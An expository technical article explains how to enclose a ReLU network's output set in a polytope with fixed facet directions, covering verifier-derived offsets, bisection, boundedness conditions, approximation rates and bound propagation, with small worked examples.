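# Enclosing a neural network's output set with a polytope whose facet directions are fixed in advance

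## How a verifier's bounds become a polytope around the output set

Neural network verification means proving statements about a trained network that hold for every input in a chosen set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. One standard task is to enclose the network's outputs, which means finding a simple shape and proving that it contains the output for every allowed input. One way to build such a shape starts with a list of directions in the output space, fixed in advance. A program called a verifier computes a proven upper bound on how far the outputs extend in each direction, and the shape is the region where all the bounds hold. This region is a polytope, a body with flat sides such as a cube or a pyramid, and each direction is perpendicular to one of its sides, or facets.

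Engineers used this construction to enclose sets of physical states in hybrid systems before it was applied to neural networks. Hybrid systems combine continuous change with discrete switching, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off. *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* (2016) defines both the bounds and the polytope in the form that papers on neural networks use.

### The network and its output set

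Most of this work concerns feedforward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through a sequence of layers without looping back. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020) write layer i as zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed function σ to each entry. For the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(v) = max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive if its input is negative. Once we know which neurons are active, the rest of the network is linear, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

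The whole network computes a function f. The input set X contains the inputs for which someone wants a guarantee. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input, such as a sensor reading plus or minus its known error. The output set f(X) contains all the outputs the network produces on X. In control papers, it is called the reachable set.

A network small enough to solve by hand has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between -1 and 1, and two outputs y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ - x₂). Set s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ - x₂. Then |s| + |t| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it never exceeds 2, and every pair (s, t) within that limit comes from some allowed input. The pairs therefore fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2). The two ReLUs treat the four quarters of the diamond differently:

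- Where s and t are both positive, both neurons are active and the quarter passes through unchanged, as the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
- Where only s is positive, the quarter flattens onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). Where only t is positive, it flattens onto the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
- Where neither is positive, the whole quarter collapses to the point (0, 0).

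The segments and the point already belong to the triangle. The output set is that triangle, and its area is 2.

This case-by-case method becomes impractical on larger networks because N neurons can have up to 2^N patterns of active and inactive. Strong, Wu and colleagues note in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) that exact methods represent the output set as a union of polytopes whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Sharifi and Fazlyab call the exact set "computationally prohibitive" to find in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024). The practical substitute is an over-approximation, a set that provably contains the whole output set and possibly some extra points.

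### Why an enclosure and not a yes or no

Verifiers mostly check one property at a time. A typical query, in an example from Strong and colleagues, is whether a driving network could ever advise holding the present course while the car approaches an obstacle. If the answer is no, it holds for every input in the set. That is enough when an engineer cares about a single property and can state it beforehand.

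Verification questions are often quantitative. Strong and colleagues take a network that steers a car from camera images and ask how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if each pixel were wrong by up to 5%. Checking whether the angle stays below one threshold answers this poorly, and so does a very loose enclosure. They remark that knowing the extreme steering angle lies somewhere between -40 and 80 degrees is probably not informative enough to support a guarantee. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) is devoted to this kind of question and computes a guaranteed minimum and maximum for a network's output over a polyhedron of inputs. A guaranteed range for each output already encloses the output set in a box.

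The same enclosure can also be used to check any number of unsafe regions, including ones specified later. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) prove in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* that a network is safe if a set containing all its outputs does not intersect the unsafe region. The enclosure needs to be tight as well as valid, because an overlap with an unsafe region may consist entirely of points that the network never produces, which leaves a true property unproven. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason why methods based on over-approximation can fail on properties that hold.

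In feedback control, the controller's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the next input, so analyzing each step requires the set of states that the previous step could have produced. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, distinguish verifying a network in a loop from verifying it alone because the loop requires an explicit set at every iteration, which a verifier's "yes" answer doesn't provide. Any excess in one step's set enters the next step's input, so looseness accumulates. No further sets are needed if the enclosure of the next states fits inside the set of present states, because a system that starts in that set then stays in it at every later step. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use a verifier to check this for a box of states.

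### The procedure and why it is sound

For a direction c, a vector in the output space, the product c·y = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … measures how far the output y lies along c. The support function of the output set is the largest such value:

h(c) = max c·y over all y in f(X) = max c·f(x) over all x in X.

The maximum exists because a ReLU network is continuous and the input set is closed and bounded. If a line perpendicular to c slides outwards along c until it is about to lose contact with the set, h(c) gives the position where it stops. For the direction (1, 0), h(c) is the largest y₁. For (-1, 0) it is minus the smallest y₁, and for (1, 1) it is the largest sum y₁ + y₂. In the small network these three values are 2, 0 and 2.

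The polytope then takes three steps.

1. Fix directions c₁, …, cₘ in the output space.
2. For each direction cᵢ, obtain a number dᵢ together with a proof that cᵢ·f(x) ≤ dᵢ for every x in X. This number is the offset. The best possible offset is h(cᵢ), and any larger number is also valid.
3. Keep the points y that satisfy cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

Each inequality in step 3 describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the intersection of these half-spaces is bounded, it is a template polytope. The directions are the template, and only the offsets have to be computed. Papers usually stack the directions as the rows of a matrix C and write the polytope as Cy ≤ d.

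The polytope contains the output set. Any output y equals f(x) for some x in X. For every i, cᵢ·y = cᵢ·f(x) ≤ h(cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ, so y lies in every half-space and therefore in their intersection, which is the polytope.

The offsets do not need to be exact. Any upper bound on the largest value of c·f(x) gives a half-space that contains the output set, as Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) also state in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*. The m maximisation problems in Step 2 are independent, so they can run on separate machines or even with different verifiers, and an engineer can tighten the offset of a loose facet without changing the others. For given directions, the smallest polytope that contains the output set has dᵢ = h(cᵢ) for every i.

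### An offset from a verifier that only answers true, false or unknown

Some verifiers compute a bound on c·f(x) directly, using methods such as bound propagation or integer programming. Others only check proposed bounds. α,β-CROWN, which Song and colleagues use for their invariant boxes, takes a network, a box of inputs, a polytope Cy ≤ d and a time limit. It returns "true" if it proves that every input in the box leads to an output in the polytope, "false" if it proves that at least one input leads outside it, and "unknown" if it proves neither.

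(The vocabulary varies, and sometimes flips. In the convention of *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) a query is satisfiable if some input produces an output with a stated property. To establish an offset in that convention one takes the violation c·y > d as the property, and "unsatisfiable" is then the welcome result.)

Bisection, which Strong and colleagues describe as a well-established baseline, turns a verifier's verdicts into an offset. It starts with two numbers ℓ and u such that h(c) lies between them. Any valid upper bound that is quick to compute will do for u, and ℓ can be the value of c·f(x) at any one allowed input x, because that value cannot exceed the maximum. Each query checks whether c·f(x) ≤ m for every x in X, where m is the midpoint of ℓ and u. A "true" verdict lowers u to m and a "false" verdict raises ℓ to m, so the interval halves either way.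 Ten queries shrink an interval of width 100 to 100/1,024, or about 0.098. The final u is the offset.

For the direction (1, 1) in the small network the true maximum is 2. Starting from 0 and 5, four queries run as follows.

| Query: is y₁ + y₂ ≤ m for every input? | Verdict | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2.5 | true | 0 to 2.5 |
| m = 1.25 | false | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| m = 1.875 | false | 1.875 to 2.5 |
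| m = 2.1875 | true | 1.875 to 2.1875 |

The offset after four queries is 2.1875. Suppose instead that the verifier runs out of time on the fourth query and returns "unknown". The search then continues as if the verdict had been "false": it raises ℓ to 2.1875 and tries a larger m, for which the proof is usually easier. Now ℓ is no longer a proven lower bound, and here it is wrong, because the true maximum is 2. The width of the final interval therefore no longer measures how loose the offset is. But u moves only on a "true", so its final value is always a proven upper bound. Even if every query returned "unknown", the offset would stay at its starting value of 5, which is valid but useless in practice.

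The same reasoning covers a wrong "false". Liu and colleagues point out that a solver working with over-approximations may report a violation when the property actually holds. Here that only stops the search from going lower. The polytope relies on one quality of the verifier, which their survey calls soundness: when the solver reports that a property holds, it holds. Completeness, which rules out "unknown" and false alarms, buys tightness. All the methods in their survey are sound, and only some are complete. (They leave rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic outside its scope, and a "true" that rests on a rounding error would break the proof.)

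Bisection requires many runs of the verifier: twenty directions at 10 queries each take 200. Strong and colleagues object that these runs take a lot of computation and overlap heavily, so they build the maximisation into the verifier itself. Bisection can still be the better option. Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, bounded the outputs of spiking networks, whose neurons fire in pulses, by binary search, running a verifier at each step, because computing the maximum directly with their solver often timed out.

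### When the polytope is bounded

The intersection of valid half-spaces can still be unbounded. In the small network, for example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all have an exact offset of 2, and the resulting region contains the point (-1000, -1000).

A nonempty intersection of half-spaces cᵢ·y ≤ dᵢ is bounded if and only if the directions cᵢ positively span the output space, meaning that every vector is a sum of the directions with nonnegative weights. Forstater and Strohmer (2026) prove this in *Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames*, and it applies here because an enclosure of an output set is never empty. The proof gives explicit bounds when the directions positively span the space. If the unit vector along coordinate j is a sum of the cᵢ with weights aᵢ ≥ 0, then yⱼ is the same weighted sum of the products cᵢ·y, so it is at most the same weighted sum of the offsets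 dᵢ. The opposite unit vector gives a lower bound in the same way. If the directions do not positively span the space, they all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Some nonzero vector v then has cᵢ·v ≤ 0 for every i, so moving from any point of the region along v never violates an inequality, and the region is unbounded.

Whether the polytope is bounded depends only on the directions, not on how tight the offsets are, so an engineer can check it before running the verifier. The polytope is bounded if the directions span the space and some strictly positive weights make their weighted sum zero. Checking whether such weights exist is a small linear feasibility problem. The spanning condition is necessary because (1, 0) and (-1, 0) sum to zero but enclose only an infinite strip in the plane.

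A bounded polytope in n dimensions needs at least n + 1 facet directions. A set of only n directions either fails to span the space or is linearly independent, and in the second case no strictly positive weights make the weighted sum zero. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026) gives a standard set of the minimum size, made up of the n unit vectors and the negative of their sum. A box uses 2n directions, two for each output. For a network with 10 outputs, the minimal set has 11 directions and the box has 20.

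Directions picked at random need more care than these counts suggest. Forstater and Strohmer use a theorem by Wendel to show that 2n vectors drawn independently and uniformly from all directions positively span n-dimensional space with probability exactly one half. Twenty random directions around a ten-dimensional output set would therefore leave the enclosure unbounded half the time. By a bound in the same paper, 43 directions are enough to close it with 99% probability. Another method needs fewer directions. If the directions already span the space in the ordinary sense, adding one equal to minus their average always closes the region.

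### Four directions against three

Suppose the verifier returns exact offsets for the small network. The four axis directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (-1, 0) and (0, -1) then have offsets 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the polytope is the square in which y₁ and y₂ each run from 0 to 2. Its area is 4, twice that of the output set. Each side touches the output set, so no better verifier could shrink the square. But the corner (2, 2) is far from anything the network produces. Reaching it would require s = t = 2 and hence x₁ = 2, which is outside the input set.

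The three directions (-1, 0), (0, -1) and (1, 1) are the minimal set for two dimensions with all signs reversed. They sum to zero, so the polytope is bounded. Their exact offsets are 0, 0 and 2, which give y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. These inequalities describe exactly the triangle. They also imply the square's upper limits, so those need no separate queries. For example, (1, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (0, -1), so y₁ is at most 2 + 0 = 2.

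Suppose the requirement is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3, which the network meets. The square is too large to prove this, because y₁ + y₂ = 4 at its corner (2, 2). The triangle's offset for y₁ + y₂ is 2, which is below the limit of 3, so the requirement is proved. Whenever a safety requirement is a linear inequality, Khalife and colleagues recommend including its direction in the list and comparing the offset with the limit.

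The three directions don't always give a tighter polytope than the four axis directions. If the network is instead y₁ = max(0, 2x₁) and y₂ = max(0, 2x₂), the output set is the full square of area 4, which the axis directions enclose exactly. The three directions, with offset 4 for (1, 1), give a triangle of area 8, twice the area of the square.

Entesari and Fazlyab call this kind of excess "shape mismatch error", which occurs when the directions do not fit the set, even though the offsets are exact. They distinguish it from "propagation error", which occurs when the verifier's offsets lie above the true maxima. In the original network, with the other two offsets exact, an offset of d for (1, 1) gives a triangle of area d²/2. The offset of 2.5 after the first bisection query gives an area of 3.125, still less than the square's area with all four offsets exact. The verifier could overshoot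 the true maximum by about 40%, up to roughly 2.83, before the triangle became as large as the square.

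## What geometry proves about a finite set of directions

The excess of a template polytope over the output set has three sources. Write Y for the output set f(X). Each set in this list contains the one before it:

- Y itself
- the convex hull of Y, which is the smallest convex set that contains Y
- the polytope with the chosen directions and the exact offsets h(cᵢ)
- the polytope with the same directions and the offsets dᵢ that the verifier proved

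The enclosing polytope can be larger than the output set Y for three reasons. Every polytope is convex and Y may not be, so the polytope must contain the convex hull of Y, which adds a convexity excess. A finite list of directions may lack some of the hull's facet directions, which adds a direction excess even when the offsets are exact. Loose offsets add an offset excess. The volumes of these three excesses sum to the total volume by which the polytope exceeds Y.

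Entesari and Fazlyab divide the same total into two errors. Their propagation error is the offset excess, and their shape mismatch error combines the convexity excess and the direction excess. Separating these last two is useful because better directions shrink the direction excess but not the convexity excess. In the small network, the output set is a triangle, so there is no convexity excess. The square around it has a surplus area of 2, all of it direction excess. The triangle with the offset 2.5 has a surplus area of 1.125, all of it offset excess.

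### Points that no direction can remove

Two ReLUs are enough for a network to map one input x in [-1, 1] to the two outputs y₁ = x and y₂ = |x|, since x = max(0, x) - max(0, -x) and |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, -x). The network's output set is a V with its point at (0, 0) and its tips at (-1, 1) and (1, 1). The network never outputs (0, 1), because y₁ = 0 only when x = 0, and then y₂ is also 0.

Yet every enclosure made of half-spaces contains (0, 1), although that point lies about 0.71 from the nearest output. For any direction c with a valid offset d, c·(-1, 1) ≤ d and c·(1, 1) ≤ d, because both tips are outputs. Averaging these two inequalities gives c·(0, 1) ≤ d. The same averaging works for every point of the hull, which is the filled triangle between the arms and has area 1, even though the V itself has area 0.

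How much the convexity excess matters depends on the requirement. For a linear inequality c·y ≤ b, it never prevents a proof, because c·y has the same maximum over the hull as over Y. If the unsafe region is a small disc around (0, 1), the network is safe, but no template polytope can prove it. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the sets that piecewise linear systems reach from a polyhedron as non-convex, so engineers who analyze ReLU controllers should expect this problem.

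To fix this, we can cut the input set into pieces, enclose the outputs of each piece in its own polytope, and take the union. The union contains Y because every input belongs to some piece. If we cut the interval at 0, each piece produces one arm of the V, which is a segment and therefore convex. With exact offsets, the four diagonal directions (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1) give a polytope equal to each arm, so the union equals the V.

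With the four axis directions, the same cut does not shrink the enclosure. The two arms get the boxes [-1, 0] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 1], whose union is the box that encloses the uncut V, and both boxes contain (0, 1). The cut removes the convexity excess but introduces a direction excess. Cutting each arm into k equal pieces reduces the boxes to squares of side 1/k, with a total area of 2/k.

Cutting away from the kink helps less than cutting at it. If we cut at 0.2, for example, the hull for the left piece still contains (0, 1/3). But wherever we cut, the convexity excess goes to zero as the pieces shrink. Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If no two inputs in a piece are more than ρ apart, then no two of its outputs are more than Lρ apart, and neither are any two points in the hull of those outputs. The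 convexity excess is therefore at most Lρ.

Splitting the input set adds computation because each piece needs its own maximum in every direction. Halving the range of each of 10 inputs makes 1,024 pieces, so 20 directions require 20,480 separate maxima. In a feedback loop, each polytope in the union becomes an input set for the next step. If every step splits its input sets again, the number of polytopes multiplies. Merging polytopes keeps the number down but brings back some of the excess that splitting removed.

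Splitting the input set also tends to tighten the offsets, and Entesari and Fazlyab recommend it for this. Their branch and bound method splits the inputs while it searches for the maximum along one direction, then returns a single offset for the whole input set. This reduces the offset excess but leaves the convexity excess unchanged, because the method does not keep a separate polytope for each piece.

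### Distance as a difference of support functions

Direction excess and offset excess are gaps between convex sets, and support functions measure such gaps exactly. The usual measure is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other. Brunel (2017), in *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets*, states the formula for convex bodies G and P:

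distance(G, P) = max |h_P(u) - h_G(u)| over all vectors u of length 1.

When P contains G, the difference between their support functions is never negative, so the absolute value is unnecessary and the formula has a short proof. Let p be the point of P farthest from G, let q be the point of G nearest to p, and let u be the unit vector from q towards p. No point of G lies farther along u than q, so in direction u the support functions differ by at least the distance from q to p. They can't differ by more in any direction, because every point of P lies within that distance of G.

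For the small network's triangle and the square around it, the largest difference occurs along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The square extends 2√2 in that direction and the triangle √2, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. This is also the distance from the corner (2, 2) to the triangle. The formula requires convex sets. The V and its filled triangle have the same support function, so the formula would give a distance of zero, although they are 0.71 apart.

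Applying the formula to a template polytope requires its extent in directions that are not on the list. The weighted sums of offsets that bounded the coordinates earlier also bound the extent along any other direction u, and by linear programming duality, the smallest such sum is the exact extent. In the plane, with exact offsets, this extent depends only on the offsets of the nearest listed direction on each side of u.

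### Round sets and flat sets

For a disc of radius 1 and m evenly spaced directions, the exact offsets all equal 1, and the polytope is a regular m-sided polygon whose sides touch the disc. Neighbouring directions are an angle 2π/m apart. The unit vector u midway between two of them equals their sum divided by 2cos(π/m), so the polygon extends 1/cos(π/m) along u, while the disc extends 1. The error is therefore 1/cos(π/m) - 1, which is close to π²/(2m²) for large m. *From Circles to Convex Bodies* (Hoehner, 2025) derives the same leading term for a polygon inscribed in the disc.

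Suppose the set is a segment of length L instead of a disc, and its normal lies midway between two directions an angle δ apart. Each direction makes an angle δ/2 with the normal, and the segment extends (L/2)·sin(δ/2) from its midpoint along each. The two half-spaces meet at a corner (L/2)·tan(δ/2) above the midpoint. The segment has no height, so the corner's height is the error. For small δ, this error is proportional to δ, while the disc's error is proportional to δ².

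| Evenly spaced directions | Error for a disc of radius 1 | Error for a segment of length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.414 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.082 | 0.414 |
| 16 | 0.020 | 0.199 |
| 32 | 0.005 | 0.098 |

Doubling the number of directions divides the disc's error by about four and the segment's by about two. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 23 directions for the disc and 315 for the segment.

The difference comes from where the half-spaces touch each set. As the direction turns, the contact point slides along the disc's circle, so each side of the polygon covers a short arc. On the segment, the contact point stays at one end until the direction passes the normal, then jumps to the other end. Two neighbouring half-spaces with directions on either side of the normal therefore touch opposite ends of the segment, leaving a gap between the polytope and the segment's interior.

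But if the segment's orientation is known, four directions are enough to enclose it exactly, namely its two normals and the two directions along it. The 315 directions are needed when the list must be fixed before the orientation is known.

A ReLU network's output set is a union of polytopes, so its hull is also a polytope. If the list contains the normal of every facet, as the three directions did for the small network's triangle, the direction excess is zero. If the list misses a normal, the error near that facet shrinks only in proportion to the angle, and it is larger for longer facets. When the hull has many short facets and the list is coarse, the error shrinks with the square of the angle, as it does for a round set, until the directions are closer together than the facet normals.

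Brunel's survey includes a bound that covers direction excess and offset excess at once. Suppose that the hull contains a ball of radius r and lies inside a ball of radius R with the same centre. Suppose also that every unit vector lies within a distance s < 1 of some listed unit direction, and that each offset is within η < r of the true maximum. Then the distance between the hull and the polytope is at most

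(ηR/r)·(1 + η/r)/(1 - η/r) + 2Rs/(1 - s).

The last term, which concerns the directions, is linear in s because the bound has to hold for flat bodies as well as round ones. It can be much larger than the actual error. For 16 evenly spaced directions and R = 1, the term is about 0.49, whereas the actual error for the disc is 0.020.

The factor R/r in the offset term means that loose offsets cause larger errors on elongated or sharply pointed sets. In the small network, if each of the triangle's three sides moves outwards by 0.1, the corner at (2, 0) moves by 0.26, because two sides that meet at a sharp angle push their common corner farther than either side moves. Around the centre of the triangle's inscribed circle, R/r is 2.61, which is the ratio of the corner's movement to that of the sides.

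### How many directions an accuracy requires

In n dimensions, the unit vectors form a sphere of dimension n - 1. Covering it so that every unit vector lies within s of a listed direction takes on the order of (1/s)^(n-1) directions (Kamenev, 2018, *Optimal non-adaptive approximation of convex bodies by polytopes*). If the error ε is proportional to s, as for the segment, the list needs about (1/ε)^(n-1) directions. If the error is proportional to s², as for the disc, it needs only about (1/ε)^((n-1)/2).

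The literature gives two rates that seem to conflict. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) states that order 1/ε^(n-1) directions bring the polytope within ε of a convex set, relative to the set's size, "and this bound is optimal". Dudley's 1974 theorem gives a smaller number. As Hoehner states it, for every convex body and every ε up to 1, some polytope contains the body, stays within ε of it, and has at most about (diameter/ε)^((n-1)/2) facets. Bronshtein and Ivanov proved the corresponding bound on the number of vertices for polytopes inside the body.

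Ignoring constant factors, for an error of 0.01 this is 10,000 directions compared with 100 in three dimensions, and 10¹⁸ compared with 10⁹ in ten dimensions.

Kamenev shows when the claim of optimality holds. He separates non-adaptive methods, which fix all m directions beforehand, from adaptive ones, which choose new directions based on earlier results. For non-adaptive methods that use the support function, the guaranteed error is of order m^(-1/(n-1)), and for every choice of directions there is a convex body with an error of that order. He credits this lower bound to a 1980 paper by Sonnevend. Solving it for m gives the rate of Bogomolov and colleagues. The best polytope for a given body and the best adaptive methods reach an error of order m^(-2/(n-1)), which is Dudley's rate.

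A version of the segment argument explains the lower bound in every dimension. Given any list of directions, let u be the unit vector whose angle θ to the nearest listed direction is largest. Suppose the set to be enclosed is a flat disc of radius 1 perpendicular to u. In a direction at angle φ from u, the disc extends sin φ from its centre, and a point at height t above the centre extends t·cos φ. If φ is less than a right angle, the point satisfies that direction's inequality when t ≤ tan φ. Otherwise, the direction doesn't limit the point's height. Every listed direction has φ ≥ θ, so the polytope contains the point at height tan θ, and the error is at least tan θ. Bringing θ below ε requires a listed direction within angle ε of every point on the sphere, which takes order ε^-(n-1) directions.

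So the 2018 claim is right for a template in the strict sense and wrong as a statement about polytopes in general. Its authors' own figure for the plane already departs from it. They write that for n = 2 the number can fall to order 1/√ε, where their general formula gives 1/ε. The lower figure is Dudley's rate, and the segment shows that no list fixed in advance can guarantee it. (They use it to justify breaking large systems into two-dimensional blocks.)

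Dudley's construction needs fewer directions because it derives them from the body. Har-Peled and Jones (2019), in *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation*, surround the body with a large sphere and spread points over it at a spacing proportional to √ε. The line from each point to the nearest point on the body gives the normal of one half-space. Above a flat facet, many of these lines are parallel to the facet's normal, so the list includes that normal without a separate search. Kamenev analyzes a method of this kind and proves that its error is quadratic in the spacing for every convex body. An engineer with a verifier can't apply such a method directly, because a verifier bounds the output along a given direction and does not find the nearest point of the hull. Dudley's theorem guarantees that a good list exists but does not provide a way to find it from support values. Rules that adapt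 the directions to the network are attempts to find such a list.

For some sets, a list fixed in advance loses little. Kamenev reports that non-adaptive methods reach the same order as adaptive ones if the boundary is smooth and its largest radius of curvature is known. The disc is the simplest example. When the curvature varies, however, equal spacing is not the best choice of directions. Hoehner describes Gruber's result that the best polytopes for a smooth body place facets with a density proportional to the square root of the curvature. Facets with evenly spaced directions touch the boundary with a density proportional to the curvature, which puts too many on the sharp bends and too few on the flatter parts. A good list therefore has more directions around the normals of the flatter parts.

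At either rate, uniform accuracy is unlikely in high dimensions. *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (2023) confirms that Dudley's number is the best possible up to constant factors when the body is a ball, so no choice of directions can improve on it there by more than a constant factor. The paper improves the bound for other shapes by replacing the body's diameter with the diameter of a ball that has the same surface area, which is much smaller for a long needle. Arya, Arya and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Bound on the Combinatorial Complexity of Approximating Polytopes*, show that a single polytope can keep the total number of faces of all dimensions, corners included, to the same order. This matters when listing the corners, because a polytope with few facets can have very many of them. For example, a box in 20 dimensions has 40 facets and more than a million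 corners.

These are worst cases over all convex sets. In any number of dimensions, 12 directions are enough to enclose a hull with 12 facets exactly, if they are the normals to those facets.

### An inner hull from sampled outputs

The formulas above compare the polytope with the convex hull of Y, which has not been computed. The convex hull of outputs obtained by running the network on sample inputs can be used instead. Each sampled output belongs to Y, so the sampled hull lies inside the hull of Y, which lies inside the polytope. The extent of the sampled hull along any direction u is the largest u·y among the samples.

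Let D be the distance between the sampled hull and the polytope. The polytope's distance from the hull of Y is at most D. If the sampled hull is within e of the hull of Y, that distance is also at least D - e. The samples can also bound the offset excess separately. In each listed direction, the offset is loose by at most the difference between it and the largest sampled value.

Four samples are enough to find the exact error for the small network. The corners (1, 1) and (1, -1) of the input box give the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the other two corners both give (0, 0). The hull of these points is the whole triangle. It equals the polytope with directions (-1, 0), (0, -1) and (1, 1), which proves that this polytope has no excess, without any theory of sampling error. For the square, the same four samples give D = √2, which is the exact error.

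When the inner and outer sets do not coincide, the value of e matters. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (Lew, Bonalli and colleagues, 2023) proves two kinds of bound. The simpler one needs only a Lipschitz constant L. If every allowed input lies within δ of a sample, the sampled hull is within Lδ of the true hull. In the small network L is √2, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes a 20 by 20 grid of 400 samples, although four samples happened to give the exact answer. With ten inputs and the same L, a grid with the same guarantee has more than 10¹⁶ points.

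Sampling only the boundary of the input set is enough if every boundary point of the output set is the image of a boundary point of the input set. This condition holds for the small network, where 57 points around the edge of the box would be enough. It can fail for ReLU networks. For example, a ReLU network that maps x in [-1, 1] to |x| has outputs from 0 to 1, but both ends of the input interval give 1, and the output 0 comes from x = 0.

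The stronger bound of Lew and colleagues is quadratic in the spacing:

e ≤ ½(L/r + H)δ².

Here the samples lie on the boundary of the input set, every boundary point is within δ of one of them, and H is a Lipschitz constant for the network's derivative. The input set must be connected, and its boundary must be smooth enough for a ball of radius r to roll along it both inside and outside. The network must have a continuous derivative, and small changes in the input must be able to move the output in every direction. The usual verification problem, a ReLU network on a box, does not meet these smoothness conditions. A box has corners, where the ball cannot roll. A ReLU network has kinks, and it can flatten whole regions of inputs, as the small network does with three quarters of its diamond. So only the linear bound applies to ReLU networks on boxes. The quadratic bound could apply to a network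 with smooth activations and a rounded input set.

With random samples, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Lew and colleagues show that M samples leave part of the boundary uncovered with probability at most N(1 - p)^M, where N is the number of balls of radius δ/2 needed to cover the boundary and p is a lower limit on the chance that one sample falls within δ/2 of any given boundary point. Under their smoothness conditions, the error for k inputs shrinks like (log M / M)^(2/(k-1)). With ten inputs, halving the error takes roughly 23 times as many samples.

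Random samples are also poor at finding corners. Brunel's survey reports that, for points drawn uniformly from a convex body, the Hausdorff error of the sampled hull falls most slowly when the body is a polytope, although the missing volume falls fastest in that case. The hull of a ReLU network's outputs is a polytope, so a large D may come from corners the samples missed rather than from a loose enclosure. A complete verifier can supply better points. When it finds an input that attains the maximum along a listed direction, the output for that input lies on the corresponding facet.

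## How the bound along one direction is computed

For a fixed direction c, adding one linear layer after the outputs of f gives a network that computes c·f(x), so any method that bounds a single-output network can compute the facet's offset. Changing c changes only the weights of that last layer.

The ReLU neurons make the bound hard to compute. Suppose a neuron's input z provably stays between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive, and Khalife and colleagues delete such neurons before the main computation. Only neurons with l < 0 < u, which could be either active or inactive, need special treatment.

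In the small network, s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ - x₂ both range from -2 to 2, so both neurons are undecided. The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each number separately, giving y₁ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 2. The resulting offset is 4, the value of y₁ + y₂ at the square's corner (2, 2).

### Mixed-integer programming

An undecided neuron with input z and output v can be described exactly by four linear inequalities and one variable a that is either 0 or 1:

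v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z - l(1 - a).

The inequalities force v = z when a = 1, and v = 0 and z ≤ 0 when a = 0. A mixed-integer solver maximises c·y subject to these inequalities, the linear equations of the layers and the limits on the inputs. It first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on c·y. Then it fixes the a variables at 0 or 1 one by one and discards every case whose bound is no higher than a value of c·y it has already found.

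When the solver finishes, the offset is exact up to the solver's tolerance. If it stops early, the best upper bound so far is still a valid offset. In 2017, Dutta and colleagues combined such a solver with local search. They used local search to find large outputs with little computation, and a mixed-integer program to certify that no larger output exists.

Eliminating a from the relaxed inequalities leaves v ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l), whose right side is the straight line through the ReLU's values at l and u. In the small network, this line is s/2 + 1 for the first neuron and t/2 + 1 for the second. Their sum is (s + t)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, so the linear program's maximum is 3. It is attained, for example, at the input (1, 0), where the relaxation allows y = (1.5, 1.5) although the network outputs (1, 1). Fixing both binary variables lowers the maximum to 2.

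In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the α,β-CROWN verifier, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write that mixed-integer solvers scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs), and that they suit only relatively shallow networks with piecewise-linear activations. Tight limits l and u help a lot. If the small network's limits had been -4 and 4, the line would have been s/2 + 2 and the first bound would have been 5 instead of 3.

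### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, the method from which α,β-CROWN takes its name, needs no solver. It carries the direction backwards through the network. Suppose that c·y is at most a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. Each output v with a positive weight gives way to a line above the ReLU, and each output with a negative weight to a line below it. The result is linear in the neurons' inputs, and these are linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the step down to the network's inputs gives a vector g and a constant k with

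c·f(x) ≤ g·x + k for every x in X.

Over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εᵢ, the right-hand side is at most g·x̂ + Σ|gᵢ|εᵢ + k, which is the offset. This offset is always valid, and computing it takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. The limits l and u come from the same procedure, applied to each hidden neuron as if it were an output.

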